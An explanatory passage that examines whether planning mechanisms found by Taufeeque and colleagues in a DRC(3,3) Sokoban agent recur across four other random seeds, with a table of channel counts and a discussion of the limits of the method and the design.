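A mechanism found in one trained network could be an accident of its random starting weights. To check this, Taufeeque and colleagues applied their automatic labelling program to the main DRC(3,3) and to four others trained from different random seeds. The program found these channels in each network:

| Network | Box moves | Agent moves | Long-term, of these | Grid-next-action | Pooled-next-action |
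|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 31 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

In every network, box channels far outnumber agent channels, and most channels hold imminent moves. The averaged kernels between the box channels extend plans both forwards and backwards. These similarities are good evidence that the main network is not an outlier. Bush and colleagues provide some independent support, since they trained their own DRC(3,3) on symbolic boards and also saw plans grow in both directions.

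The networks differ more in other respects. The second has only two long-term channels, so it can't have a separate channel for each direction. It may store distant moves in mixtures of channels that the program doesn't recognise, or it may manage with fewer distant moves. According to the paper's text, "most" of the networks show the winner-take-all pattern, and connections between directions may be weaker rather than negative. According to the caption for the same result, all of the networks show the pattern.

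The method also favours finding the same mechanism in every network. The program searches for channels that predict moves in a single direction, and the researchers then average the weights between the channels it finds. If a network stored its plan in some other way, the program would find fewer of these channels but could not show how the plan was stored. For the four additional networks, Taufeeque and colleagues report labels and weights but no interventions like those that support the account of the main network.

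The five networks all have three layers, three ticks, 32 channels per layer and the same pooling connection, and they all learned Sokoban from the same rewards. Only chance differed between them, which limits what can be concluded from their similarities. Some of the similarities clearly come from the design. For example, the pooled-next-action channels depend on the pooling connection, so a network without it could not have them in this form.

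Other similarities may come from the game. Because a box moves one square per push, any convolutional network trained on Sokoban may learn to copy planned moves one square at a time. Training more seeds would not separate the game's influence from the architecture's, but changing one while keeping the other fixed would. The architecture would be a likely cause if a DRC trained on a different grid game developed similar channels and kernels, and the game would be a likely cause if an attention-based Sokoban agent also extended its plans square by square. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer, a convolutional residual network or an LSTM without convolutions might learn a different algorithm, as might a network trained on another game.
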